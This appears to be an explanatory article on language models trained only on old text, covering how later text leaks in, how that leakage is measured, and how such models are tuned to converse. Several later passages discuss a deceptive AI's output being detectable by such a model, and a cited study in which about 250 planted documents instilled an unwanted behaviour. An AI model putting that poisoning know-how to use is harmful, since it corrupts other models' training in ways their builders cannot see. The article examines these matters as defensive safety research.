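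Deleting a label also leaves behind the text it described. If a rule removes the line naming an editor from 1950, the editor's footnotes stay in the book, and the best clue to their date is gone. Kocur instead excluded the whole document if it contained a copyright notice or an ISBN, the number that identifies a modern book.

Kocur's filter then looked for words that didn't exist before the end of 1918. Choosing them took care, because many words are older than they seem. "Telefon" appears in 72,719 of the documents, and "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914. The filter excluded any document that contained a word such as "Hitler" or "Gestapo". A document with a less reliable word, such as "internet" or "komputer", was excluded only if it also used the later spelling at least half the time.

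The years mentioned in a document were an even less reliable sign of when it was written. An encyclopedia appeared to mention 1989 because the OCR program had misread 1289. Other documents correctly mentioned later years, such as a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968 and a 1905 comic story set in 1953. To flag a document, the filter therefore required at least two late years in date phrases, along with enough of the later spelling.

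The filter, together with the checks on catalogues and duplicates, removed 3,733 documents, or 2.47% of the text. The number of documents containing "Hitler" fell from 331 to zero, but this mainly confirms that the filter ran correctly, because it was designed to delete every document with that word. Kocur's own reading of borderline cases is better evidence, and it revealed one more real leak, a pamphlet about negotiations in the spring of 1920. Later text with no tell-tale words or dates would still get through.

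For talkie, Levine and colleagues used a statistical method they call an n-gram-based anachronism classifier. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and an anachronism is a word, fact or idea that could not have appeared before the cutoff. They haven't published the details, but a simple version would compare how often each phrase occurs in text from before and after the cutoff. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

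| Phrase in the document | Uses per million words before 1931 | Uses per million words from 1931 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "signed the bill" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "President Roosevelt" | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| "New Deal legislation" | 0.01 | 1.28 | 128 |

"President Roosevelt" is weak evidence because Theodore Roosevelt was president from 1901 to 1909. If we treat the three phrases as independent, their ratios multiply to 256, so together they are 256 times as likely in a late document as in an old one. If one document in a thousand in the collection is late, the odds that this one is late rise from 1:999 to 256:999, a probability of about 20%. Another phrase with the same ratio as "New Deal legislation" would raise it to about 97%.

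The builder has to choose a threshold for removing documents. A filter that removes documents scoring above 50% would keep the document with one telling phrase and remove the one with two. Lowering the threshold to 20% would remove both, but about four out of five documents with the lower score would be genuinely old, and losing them matters because so little old text is available.

A classifier that judges whole documents has particular trouble detecting later introductions. Suppose a 300-page book from 1880 has a five-page introduction from 1950. The old pages contain thousands of phrases that point to an early date, and these can easily outweigh the few modern ones, so the whole book stays in the collection. A filter strict enough to catch the introduction would discard the old pages too. Judging each page separately would help, though a single page gives the classifier less evidence.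 Transcription errors make detection harder, because a garbled "New Deal" no longer matches the phrase the classifier learned. Levine and colleagues plan to use more advanced classifiers for future versions.

Some builders also train the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, only on old text. The usual kind starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair, so common words become single tokens. A tokenizer built from modern text would probably have a single token for "internet". Luo and colleagues built theirs from their historical collection. Kocur did the same for Polish, and the resulting tokenizer splits "smartfon" into smaller pieces.

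Using a tokenizer trained only on old text prevents very little leakage, because a model learns almost nothing about the meaning of a token that never appears in its training text. It also doesn't stop the model from learning from later documents that the other filters missed, since tokens from 1900 can still spell "New Deal". The main benefit of an old tokenizer may be that it represents old spelling more efficiently.

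### What later generations chose to keep

Even a collection in which every sentence predates the cutoff would contain some later information. Evans calls this "a shadow of the future on past data" and attributes it to people storing what they care about. For example, few scientists paid attention to Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity until 1900. It is now one of the most famous papers in biology, so libraries have good reason to preserve and scan it. A collection of surviving text from before 1890 could therefore make Mendel far more prominent than he was to readers of the time.

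The same could be true of early writing about thinking machines. Ada Lovelace's notes and *Erewhon* are easy to find today partly because later readers were interested in computers. These ideas may therefore appear more often in a vintage model's training data than in what a well-read person of 1900 had read. The effect on the model's predictions is probably small, since the texts are satire, fiction or speculation, but any effect works against the purpose of the cutoff.

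When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology still featured prominently, although it became widely known only during the pandemic. The search engine's present-day ranking had probably influenced which old pages came first. Using a modern program to choose the "best" old text carries a similar risk. Yan and colleagues, for instance, used FineWeb-Edu, whose pages were selected by a classifier trained on a 2024 language model's ratings of educational value.

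Historians have criticized talkie for paying too little attention to how its sources were selected. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) point out that much was never printed, much of what was printed has never been digitized, and most digitized handwriting has not been transcribed. They also argue that archives keep what people in power choose to keep. Some of this selection happened before the cutoff and is not temporal leakage. For example, if publishers in 1900 ignored a group of people, the group's absence from print reflects 1900. But when a library in 1960 decides which newspapers to discard, or a company in 2006 decides which shelves to scan, its choice reflects later priorities.

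A filter can't remove this influence, because it looks for later text and these documents contain none. Builders can reduce it by relying on judgements made at the time. Drinkall and colleagues did this on a small scale by always including the 10,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors considered most important, using the list as it stood at the end of each year. A builder of a model with a 1900 cutoff could give more weight to books that sold well in 1900. But this can't recover newspapers that nobody kept. Evans therefore thinks that builders can't eliminate leakage, but can reduce it enough for the models to be worth studying.

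## How is leakage measured, and can it be brought to zero?

Filters miss some later text, so builders also test the finished model. One common test measures the probability the model assigns to descriptions of events after its cutoff. In another, builders ask the model about those events and check its answers. These tests can detect leakage but can't show that a model is free of it.

### Surprise at later events

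Software usually works with natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, so researchers calculate surprisingness in bits per byte as

surprisingness = *NLL* / (ln 2 × *bytes*)

*NLL*, the negative log-likelihood, is the sum of −ln(probability) over the passage's tokens. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits. If a 100-byte description of an event has an NLL of 70 nats, its surprisingness is 70 / (0.693 × 100), or about 1.01 bits per byte. Counting bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text differently.

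Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", measured how surprising they were to talkie, and grouped them by decade. Surprisingness rises after the 1930 cutoff, most clearly in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. The clearest rise may come late because events of the 1930s mostly involved people, countries and machines that already existed in 1930. But talkie's leaked knowledge of the 1930s and 1940s would also make events from those decades less surprising, and the curve doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

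Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. They added Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model from Meta, as a control to check whether descriptions of recent events are harder for any model to predict. Llama's surprise stays roughly flat, falling slightly towards the present, while the vintage models' surprise starts to rise around their own cutoffs.

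| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte, events before cutoff | Bits per byte, events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| GPT-1900 (base) | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| talkie (base) | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 |

Llama's surprisingness also jumps after its own cutoff, by 42%, compared with 41% for talkie. This is expected if talkie has about as little information about 1950 as Llama has about 2024, although only 38 of the events fall after Llama's cutoff.

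These results show that the cutoffs had a large effect, but they don't rule out leakage, because an average can hide rare exceptions. Suppose a model averages 1.6 bits per byte on 100 events from one decade. If reading about one of those events lowered its value from 1.6 to 1.1, the average would drop to 1.595, a change too small to notice on a chart.

Kocur tested the Polish models on 14 terms from the period and 14 later ones, each in its own sentence. The largest model averaged 0.89 bits per byte on the old terms and 3.95 on the later ones, while Bielik, a modern Polish model, scored 1.39 and 1.26 respectively. Because the filter had searched for some of the later terms, Kocur repeated the test with words it had not searched for, including the Polish for "penicillin", "helicopter" and "laser", and the result was 4.00. The collection still contained at least 90 later documents, even though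 the cutoff worked extremely well by this measure.

A low value for a single phrase doesn't prove a leak either. The Polish phrase for "Second World War" scored only 0.73, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900.

### Asking about later events

To test recall, Luo and colleagues turned the same list of events into questions. They dropped descriptions that contained a year, then kept the 1,744 events that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a small modern model from Google, could date and explain. Each vintage model had to say what the event was and when it happened, and Gemini graded the answers. The strict criterion required the right year and at least one correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed criterion required only the detail.

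The conversational version of talkie recalled 34.5% of the events before its cutoff under the strict criterion and 53.3% under the relaxed one. Of the 1,025 later events, it recalled 0.0% and 0.9%, respectively. TypewriterLM did much worse on events before its cutoff. Its best version, SelfInstruct, recalled 6.2% of them under the strict criterion, and one of 1,168 later events (0.1%).

The relaxed score for later events probably overstates leakage, since a model can guess a detail from the description. Guesses can be right more often than chance would predict. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether the US economy grew at an annual rate above 2% in that quarter. They scored each model by how often it ranked a strong quarter above a weak one, so random guessing would give 0.5. A ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff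 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it could not have read about. They attribute such scores to associations with dates and eras, and recommend comparing a suspect model with one that can't know the answers instead of with chance. For a 1930 model, that could be a 1913 model asked the same questions about the 1930s.

### Why a score of zero proves little

talkie's strict score of zero sounds conclusive, but it leaves room for undetected leaks. Suppose a model would answer correctly about a fraction *f* of all later events. The probability that it gets none of 1,025 questions right is (1 − *f*)^1025. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one correct answer.

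That bound covers only the later events that talkie can demonstrably recall. It recalled 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, most of which presumably appeared in its training text. If it recalls leaked events equally well, the share of later events in its training text could be as high as 0.29% / 0.345, or about 0.85%. The same calculation gives much weaker bounds for models that recall less.

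| Model | Events before cutoff recalled | Later events recalled | Upper bound on share of later events leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (conversational) | 34.5% | 0 of 1,025 | 0.85% |
| GPT-1900 (conversational) | 5.6% | 0 of 1,246 | 4.3% |
| TypewriterLM (SelfInstruct) | 6.2% | 1 of 1,168 | 6.5% |
| talkie (base) | 2.9% | 0 of 1,025 | 10% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0% | 0 of 1,350 | none |

TimeCapsuleLLM can't answer this kind of question at all, so it would have scored zero even if its training text had covered every event on the list. The two versions of talkie share the same pretraining, but their bounds differ by a factor of twelve. Most of that gap must come from the conversational version being better at answering questions.

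Even the 0.85% bound depends on several assumptions. The most doubtful is that talkie recalls leaked events as well as legitimate ones, because a leaked event may appear in only one or two documents, while a famous event of 1910 appears in thousands. If talkie had a 5% chance of recalling a leaked event, the bound would rise to nearly 6%. The calculation also assumes that Gemini marked the answers correctly and that events are independent, although one misdated volume can leak dozens of related facts. It covers only the kind of event that Wikipedia lists and Gemini knows, so it is weak evidence about obscure ones.

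It also relies on a single answer to show whether a fact has leaked into a model. talkie gave leaked information about Roosevelt's presidency in reply to a differently worded question. It dated the New Deal correctly in reply to a question in this test's format, but in an earlier run than the one that produced the published score. talkie therefore scored zero despite visible leaks. Repeating each question would help. If a leaked fact appears in one answer in ten, a single attempt misses it 90% of the time, but twenty attempts miss it only about 12% of the time.

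Smaller tests leave more room for doubt. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* reports that the yearly ChronoGPT models never named a president elected after their cutoffs. They also gave no correct answers in 76 attempts to complete sentences about later events, compared with 76 out of 80 for earlier events. The high score on earlier events shows that the models can do the task. But the 76 attempts all involved the same six events. The 1999 model faced only six questions about events after its cutoff, and a score of zero out of six is compatible with a model that can answer up to 39% of such questions.

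### Checking the test and the text

A test that finds no leakage may be too weak to detect it. *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) notes that, for models trained up to successive dates, such probes can't distinguish a leak-free model "from an insensitive probe". Arunkumar and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared small models' scores on quarters before and after their cutoffs and found no reliable difference. The test couldn't detect knowledge of the earlier quarters, which the training text could have contained, so it had little chance of detecting a leak.

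Builders can check how sensitive a leakage test is by planting leaks. They could add known numbers of post-cutoff documents to a small model's training text and see how many it takes for each test to detect the leak. None of the vintage projects described here has reported doing this.

Another approach is to estimate whether a particular document was in a model's training data. A common method looks at the document's least probable tokens, which should be less improbable if the model was trained on it. This works badly when documents come from different periods. Arunkumar and colleagues found that such scores mostly sorted documents by period and type. A model with a 1930 cutoff will assign low probabilities to some of the vocabulary in a 1950 newspaper, whether or not a few pages of it leaked into the training data.

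Searching the training text directly is more reliable. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training collection of OLMo-2, an open model, and found that its central-bank documents stopped on 2 November 2022, a year before the official cutoff. Anyone can do the same for a vintage model if its builders publish the training text.

A search finds only what someone thinks to look for, and removing the passages it finds may make little difference. *Under the Influence* (2026) compared models trained with and without the text that supported a set of facts. When the training text was Wikipedia, the model trained on all of it learned only 261 facts that the filtered model did not.

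### A proof that depends on the dates

Economists have a formal condition for a fair test. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, call it "no training leakage". In its simplest form, it requires that

P(text was in the training data | text is in the test) = P(text was in the training data)

A text chosen for the test should be no more or less likely than other texts to have been in the model's training data. If test texts are more likely to have been in the training data, and the model does better on texts it trained on, the test will overstate the model's ability.

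*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* argues that ChronoGPT meets this condition by design. Its training data includes only texts dated on or before the cutoff, and the test includes only texts dated after it, so no text can be in both. This argument depends on the dates being right, and the paper acknowledges that wrong timestamps and digitization errors could let later information in. For example, a volume of the House's journal from the 1960s that was catalogued under 1789 would pass the date check and leak the Civil Rights Act.

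The condition also doesn't require the model to be ignorant of the future. Ludwig and colleagues point out that drawing test papers at random from a complete archive satisfies it, even if the model has read much of the archive, because the selection doesn't depend on what the model has read. Such a test can measure how well the model handles papers from that archive, but it isn't a forecast. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes how a model can learn an outcome from any text written afterwards, without seeing the test question. A forecaster therefore has to exclude every document that reveals the outcome, not only the ones in the test.

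Zero leakage is possible if the model was finished before the events happened. Ludwig and colleagues recommend using models with published, fixed parameters and testing them only on documents that appeared later. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so it can't have learned about the pandemic, even if its training text was misdated. A model trained in 2040 on a sealed copy of text collected in 2023 likewise couldn't learn about events after 2023, which is another reason to save such datasets, as Hubinger and colleagues propose. No sealed digital copy exists from 1930, and the text has since passed through libraries, publishers and scanning companies. Builders can therefore reduce leakage in a model with a 1930 cutoff but can't prove that none remains.

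### How much leakage each use can bear

A historian can recognize and ignore an occasional factual slip, such as a 1913 model mentioning the International Labour Organization, which was founded in 1919. Leaked attitudes are harder to spot. Luo and colleagues warn that their model may have absorbed social values from after 1913, which someone could detect only by drawing out particular answers and judging them. A small amount of later text probably has little effect on attitudes found throughout billions of older words, but a historian would need to be more careful with a subject where the leaked text is concentrated.

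A forecaster needs the tested events to be absent. How much a leak matters depends on how hard the questions are. If a model would correctly forecast a share *a* of events, and leaked text gives away the answers to another share *l* at random, its apparent score is

*a* + *l* × (1 − *a*)

If 1% of the answers leak, a model that would otherwise get 60% right appears to get 60.4%, which hardly matters. But on a set of surprising events where it would get only 2% right, it appears to get about 3%, which overstates its score by half. A single leaked physics textbook invalidates a test of whether a model with a 1911 cutoff can discover general relativity.

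*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) found a similar dependence on the task in modern models. Across ranking shares, predicting basketball salaries and predicting legal outcomes, strictly excluding later information reduced accuracy more on tasks that relied more on that information. To limit leakage, the forecasting benchmark *WorldReasoner* (2026) drops any question that was already open before a model's cutoff. With a vintage model, a researcher could search the training text for each test event and drop any event that appears there.

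For the safety use, leaked text matters if it raises the probability the model assigns to advanced AI, because that would also raise *p*, the probability it assigns to a deceptive AI existing. A leak about Roosevelt does no harm by itself. In the earlier example, an old-text model with a *p* of one in a billion gave a probability of about 0.00001 that a deceptive AI had written an exceptional piece of work. If leaks raised *p* to one in a million, that probability would be about 0.01, and at one in ten thousand it would be 0.5.

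Some known leaks are late enough to cause this problem. An earlier TypewriterLM probably learned about the Civil Rights Act from a passage that also mentions the fair housing law of 1968. The volume therefore dates from 1968 or later, when Congress had begun to discuss computers.

A few such documents might be enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 planted documents could produce an unwanted behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 could not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, which was the same size as talkie. Known later text makes up at least 0.04% of Kocur's collection, 250 times that share. The comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because the planted documents were designed to teach one thing, and most of Kocur's late documents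 are translated literature. But it suggests that builders should count leaked documents about AI, rather than assume they are harmless because they are a tiny share of the collection.

Better models may also need less leaked text to learn what was withheld from them. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, removed 97% of the text about Rust, a programming language, from the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters. The model still predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an equally advanced model trained on all the text. When they restored the missing text, the filtered model closed half the gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. In their experiments on chess, molecules and ordinary web text, the amount of data needed to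 regain a withheld skill also fell as models improved. Rust resembles other programming languages that stayed in the training text, so it may be easier to learn than the existence of AI would be for a model with a 1930 cutoff. Still, an amount of leakage that is harmless in talkie might cause harm in a much more capable successor.

### An experiment to find the limit

Nobody appears to have measured how much leaked text it takes for a vintage model to expect advanced AI. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers would train one model on the cleanest available text from before 1931, then train identical models on the same text plus 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 later documents that treat thinking machines as real. Comparison models would get the same numbers of later documents on another subject, such as jet aircraft, to test whether any later text has the same effect. Training each version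 from three random starting points would require 33 models. At the $67 that Kocur paid to train a model with 349 million parameters, the total would be about $2,200.

After training, the researchers would show each model articles dated 1930, 1960 and 2026, including some exceptionally good ones. They would compare the probability of a closing line that credits a machine with that of one that credits a human correspondent. The absolute probabilities would mean little, since there are many ways to credit an author, but a difference from the clean model would show how much the planted text had raised the expectation of machine authors. Some of the planted text should be single sentences in otherwise ordinary documents, because Rathi and Radford found that models can learn effectively from such short passages. Some should only hint at AI, for example by describing an office that has replaced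 its clerks.

The main difficulty is scale, because a small model may not connect what it reads about machines with the question of who wrote an article. Finding no effect at 349 million parameters would therefore be weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several sizes and look for a trend. Marosi and Antal provide some precedent, having used small models to predict how long withholding text would delay a skill in larger ones.

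The same 33 models would also show how sensitive the usual leakage tests are. If ten planted documents made a model predict machine authors, but the recall test detected nothing until there were a thousand, a model could pass the recall test and still be unsafe to use as a predictor.

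## Can such a model be made into an assistant without teaching it the present?

Post-training usually relies on material from the present. A builder may keep nearly every document written after 1930 out of a model's pretraining text, then train the model on thousands of conversations written by a chatbot from the 2020s. A builder who skips post-training is left with the base model.

### Getting answers out of a base model

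A base model may follow a question with more questions, so users get better results if they supply text that an answer would naturally follow. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, Thomas (2025) gave a small modern base model a transcript of a conversation between a "User" and a "Bot", then had it generate the bot's next line. The replies were repetitive but mostly sensible, and Thomas concluded that a good enough base model can work as a chatbot without further training.

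That model was probably trained on many such transcripts from the web. A model with a 1930 cutoff was trained on none that include a bot, so the prompt should take a form that existed at the time, such as a reader's letter to a newspaper followed by the editor's reply.

Kocur left all three Polish models as base models and tested ways of steering them. Before 1918, Polish printers used both an older and a newer spelling for many words. When Kocur put four old passages containing only the older spelling before a prompt, the newer spelling's share of the largest model's output fell from 27% to 3%. In two modern Polish models, the same passages reduced that share from over 95% to 45% and 77%. A heading labelling the text as a newspaper extract from 1905 had almost no effect on those two models, so giving examples seems to work better than describing the style.

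A base model also rarely indicates that a question makes no sense to it. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, Kocur's largest model gave 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, taking the union for a dynastic one. The models can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, or fewer than 500 Polish words, which rules out long conversations. They also reproduce the prejudices of their sources, including antisemitism, so Kocur advises against letting the public converse with them without a filter and a visible explanation.

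### Why ready-made examples defeat the cutoff

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the answers in a set of example conversations. Levine and colleagues rejected existing sets for talkie because they would bring in modern knowledge, modern style and modern expectations of a chat assistant. Those expectations matter most for the safety argument. If the examples show a machine answering a stranger's questions on any subject, the model can learn that such machines exist, even if none of the questions is about a modern topic.

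Finding text from before the cutoff that can teach a model to converse is difficult. The maker of Mr. Chatterbox, a small model trained on 28,035 Victorian books, first tried plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, but they contained too few usable exchanges. Dialogue taken from the books gave poor results. The programmer Willison (2026) reports in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model* that the maker ended up using two modern models, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, to write the conversations. Willison thinks this weakens the claim that the model used nothing from after 1899.

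GPT-1900's developers also used answers written by modern models. For one version, they removed strong opinions, political positions and "period-inappropriate moral judgments", leaving 32,489 conversations, according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. The filtering may have removed some anachronisms, but people in 1900 had plenty of strong opinions, so a model that avoids them has learned a modern trait.

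For recent cutoffs, builders can screen existing examples by date. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, the ChronoGPT team used GPT-4.1 to check whether each conversation mentioned anything that appeared or became important only after 1999. They kept only the conversations that GPT-4.1 classified as free of such material with the highest possible confidence. About 425,000 passed, including more than 67,000 that GPT-3 had written. The screen checks only what a conversation mentions, so modern style can pass through. Even if only one conversation in a thousand contained later information, that would be 425 conversations, more than the roughly 250 planted documents that changed models' behaviour in the poisoning experiments described earlier.

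The team used the same pre-2000 examples for every yearly model. This keeps later information out of the earliest model, but it also trains the 2024 model on conversations that omit the previous 25 years. The team suspects that this "anchoring" made the yearly models more alike in a stock-trading test. The models also follow instructions poorly. An automatic judge preferred their answers to those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small modern model, 12.6% to 16.8% of the time. The team attributes this mainly to pretraining, since Qwen's makers used about 31 times as much text.

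In one of the team's leakage tests, each model had to complete a sentence about a milestone in AI in 2022. The right answer was "ChatGPT", and the 1999 model wrote "Chatbot". This counted as wrong, which is reasonable for a forecasting model, but for the safety argument the general idea matters more than the product's name. The model may have picked up the answer from its training on hundreds of thousands of assistant conversations. But GPT-2, which had no such training, wrote "The AI Bot", so the wording of the sentence may be enough to produce such an answer. Testing the 1999 base model on the same sentence would help settle whether the assistant training was responsible.

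Kelly and colleagues chose training examples on subjects that depend less on the date. About half are maths and programming exercises, and the rest teach the model to follow instructions exactly. Their filters removed less than 1% of the examples in two maths collections, but 15% in the largest instruction-following collection. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, their tuned 2024 model averaged 31.3% and ChronoGPT's averaged 25.0%. Some of that gain must come from a larger model and more pretraining text. This approach suits a 2013 cutoff better than a 1930 one, because a Python exercise would teach a 1930 model about computers.

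### How talkie learned to converse

Levine and colleagues post-trained talkie in three stages. They began with old books that have a regular structure, including etiquette manuals (such as *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette*, from 1859), letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and collections of fables. These are easy to turn into questions and answers. For example, a recipe's title can become a request and the recipe the reply. The team fine-tuned the base model on these pairs in a simple chat format.

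For the second stage, they generated prompts for a range of tasks, such as summarizing a document or keeping up a conversation over several turns. talkie wrote replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, judged them. The training method, direct preference optimization, takes a better reply *a* and a worse reply *b* to the same prompt and minimizes

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(*a*) / π₀(*a*)) − ln(π(*b*) / π₀(*b*))])

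Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it, β is a constant, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). The two models are identical at the start, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1, doubling the probability of the better reply and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss to about 0.22. On prompts kept out of training, talkie's average score for following instructions, as rated by Claude Sonnet, rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. But Claude Sonnet was also used to train talkie, so some of the rise may only show that talkie had learned Claude Sonnet's preferences.

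In the final stage, Claude Opus 4.6, a larger Anthropic model, held conversations with talkie. Levine and colleagues kept the best ones and fine-tuned talkie on them to correct its remaining conversational faults.

Talkie's developers admit that feedback from a modern model "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this training, the earlier 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles, the numbered lists typical of web articles and chatbots. Its pretraining text would not have taught it to answer everyday questions this way.

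The second stage passes on style much better than facts. In the formula, both replies come from talkie, and Claude Sonnet only chooses between them, which conveys at most one bit of information. A hundred-word answer written by a modern model carries several hundred bits, at roughly one bit per byte. A judge therefore can't easily teach talkie a later president's name if talkie never writes it. But if talkie occasionally writes the name because of a leak in pretraining, a judge that picks correct answers will make it more common. Thousands of choices in favour of the same format can also establish a habit like the lists.

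The final stage is riskier because the conversations contain text written by Claude Opus. Levine and colleagues don't say whether talkie learned to predict that text or only its own replies. Even if it learned to predict only its replies, it learned to respond to questions from a 2020s model.

Modern feedback hasn't removed all of talkie's period character. The historian who writes Res Obscura compared poems by talkie and GPT-5.5 and found talkie's doggerel more historically authentic and much less like that of a chatbot trained to please. This is one reader's impression, and period style may be easier to preserve in a poem than in advice or explanation, where chatbots have a more fixed style.

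### Answers made only of old words

Luo and colleagues argue that removing later facts from modern answers is not enough, because the choice and frequency of words also carry modern influence. They therefore restrict the vocabulary of every answer that TypewriterLM trains on. Let *V*(*p*) be the set of words in a source passage *p* from 1913 or earlier, and *A* a short list of function words such as "the", "this" and "thou". An answer is acceptable only if every word in it belongs to

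*V*(*p*) ∪ *A*

Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. A program discards any answer that breaks the rule, with some allowance for word endings and transcription errors.

Suppose a household manual contains this passage: "To remove ink from linen, dip the stained part in warm milk, and let it lie an hour. If the stain remain, rub it with lemon and salt." The question might be "How can I get ink out of linen?"

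| Possible answer | Result |
|---|---|
| "Dip the stained part in warm milk. If the stain remains, rub it with lemon and salt." | accepted, since "remains" is a form of "remain" |
| "Soak the fabric in warm milk." | rejected, because "soak" and "fabric" are not in the passage |
| "Let it lie in milk for 60 minutes." | rejected, because "60" and "minutes" are not in the passage |

The rule restricts which words can be used but not what they mean together. From "The clerk composed the letter and the machine printed it", it would allow "The machine composed the letter". Such errors are probably rare, but they would teach the model exactly the idea that must be kept out for the safety argument to hold.

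The questions don't have to come from before the cutoff. Luo and colleagues selected 1,000 answers with the help of an AI judge, had Claude Opus write a question for each, and checked the questions by hand for knowledge from after the cutoff. They then used these examples to fine-tune their own 1913 base model to write a question for a given answer. It wrote questions for a much larger set of answers, and an AI judge kept 287,860 coherent pairs. This method has much less modern influence than ordinary post-training, but the old model still learned to ask questions from Claude's examples, and AI judges helped select the data.

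Two conversational versions were trained. The LIMA version, named after an earlier method that uses a few carefully chosen examples, made 15 passes over the 1,000 pairs and 30 longer dialogues. Those dialogues drew on catechisms, literary exchanges and parliamentary debates. The SelfInstruct version made one pass over the 287,860 pairs.

To measure how much these restrictions hurt performance, Luo and colleagues compared both versions with GPT-1900 on 376 prompts that a historical model could plausibly answer, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The LIMA version won 46.5% of the comparisons and the SelfInstruct version won 42.0%. With 376 prompts, two equally good models could produce a 46.5% result by chance, but 42.0% is probably a real deficit. TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, and its base version did better on three general tests, so it should have won. The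 strict tuning seems to have removed that advantage, although a modern judge may also favour answers that sound modern.

On the 263 IFEval prompts that suited historical models, neither the SelfInstruct version nor the LIMA version differed significantly from GPT-1900 on any of four measures. SelfInstruct did not differ significantly from talkie on three of the four, while LIMA was significantly worse than talkie on all of them. SelfInstruct's result is respectable because talkie is nearly twice its size and had direct feedback from a modern model. But 263 prompts are too few to show that the models are equally good.

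### What tuning adds and what it damages

Luo and colleagues tested the base and conversational versions on the same historical events, so comparing the two indicates how much later knowledge post-training added. The recall figures below use their relaxed criterion, and surprisingness is measured in bits per byte.

| Version | Events before cutoff recalled | Later events recalled | Surprisingness of events before cutoff |
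|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 8.8% | 0.3% | 1.14 |
| talkie, conversational | 53.3% | 0.9% | 1.32 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 6.1% | 0.4% | 1.24 |
| TypewriterLM, LIMA | 20.5% | 0.3% | 1.96 |
| TypewriterLM, SelfInstruct | 20.3% | 0.6% | 1.23 |

Post-training raised talkie's recall about sixfold for earlier events and threefold for later ones. If it had taught talkie many later facts, recall of later events should have risen by the larger factor. The pattern suggests that post-training mostly helped talkie express what it already knew. The evidence is thin, because recall of later events rose only from three to nine out of 1,025. The test also can't detect whether post-training gave talkie a modern manner or a new expectation that machines answer questions.

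The last column is more directly relevant to the safety argument, which depends on the model's probabilities reflecting what people of the time would have written. talkie became 16% worse at predicting descriptions of events before its cutoff. The LIMA version became almost 60% worse, perhaps because 15 passes over so few examples pulled it too far from ordinary prose. SelfInstruct did not get worse. Tuning a model to answer questions therefore needn't damage its predictions, at least on this test.

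### Which method suits a safe predictor?

A base model fits the safety proposal best, because conditioning doesn't require an assistant. A user could give a 1930 model the title of a journal article, the name of a respected author and an opening paragraph, then let it continue the text. This is inconvenient, and the user has to decide whether the continuation fits the request, but it avoids the modern examples and judges that could teach the model about AI.

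If users need direct answers, fine-tuning on old text is the next best choice. The SelfInstruct results show that it can preserve the model's predictions. Builders could make the method stricter by taking the 1,000 starting questions from old examination papers, catechisms and readers' letters instead of having Claude write them. They could also present the answers as the work of a person, such as a newspaper editor or an encyclopedist. The model would then learn that people answer questions, which it had already read many times. Without a modern judge, such a model would probably follow instructions less well. After only this kind of tuning, talkie received 2.0 out of 5 from Claude Sonnet.

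Levine and colleagues hope to replace the modern judge with one of their own vintage base models once those are good enough. They haven't said how this would work. One way would be to show the base model a question, a reply and the start of an editor's comment, then compare the probabilities of "an excellent answer" and "a foolish answer". This would keep out the preferences of modern chatbots, which would help historians who want a model to have the manners of its period as well as the facts.

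The judge would have to recognize a good answer, though, and the present models have too little knowledge to do that reliably. A weak judge might reward confident, old-fashioned prose whether or not it was true. Even a better judge from the period would leave a safety problem, because the model would still be trained to win approval. Preference training raises the probability of replies the judge rates highly, so the model's probabilities no longer estimate only what someone in 1930 would have written.

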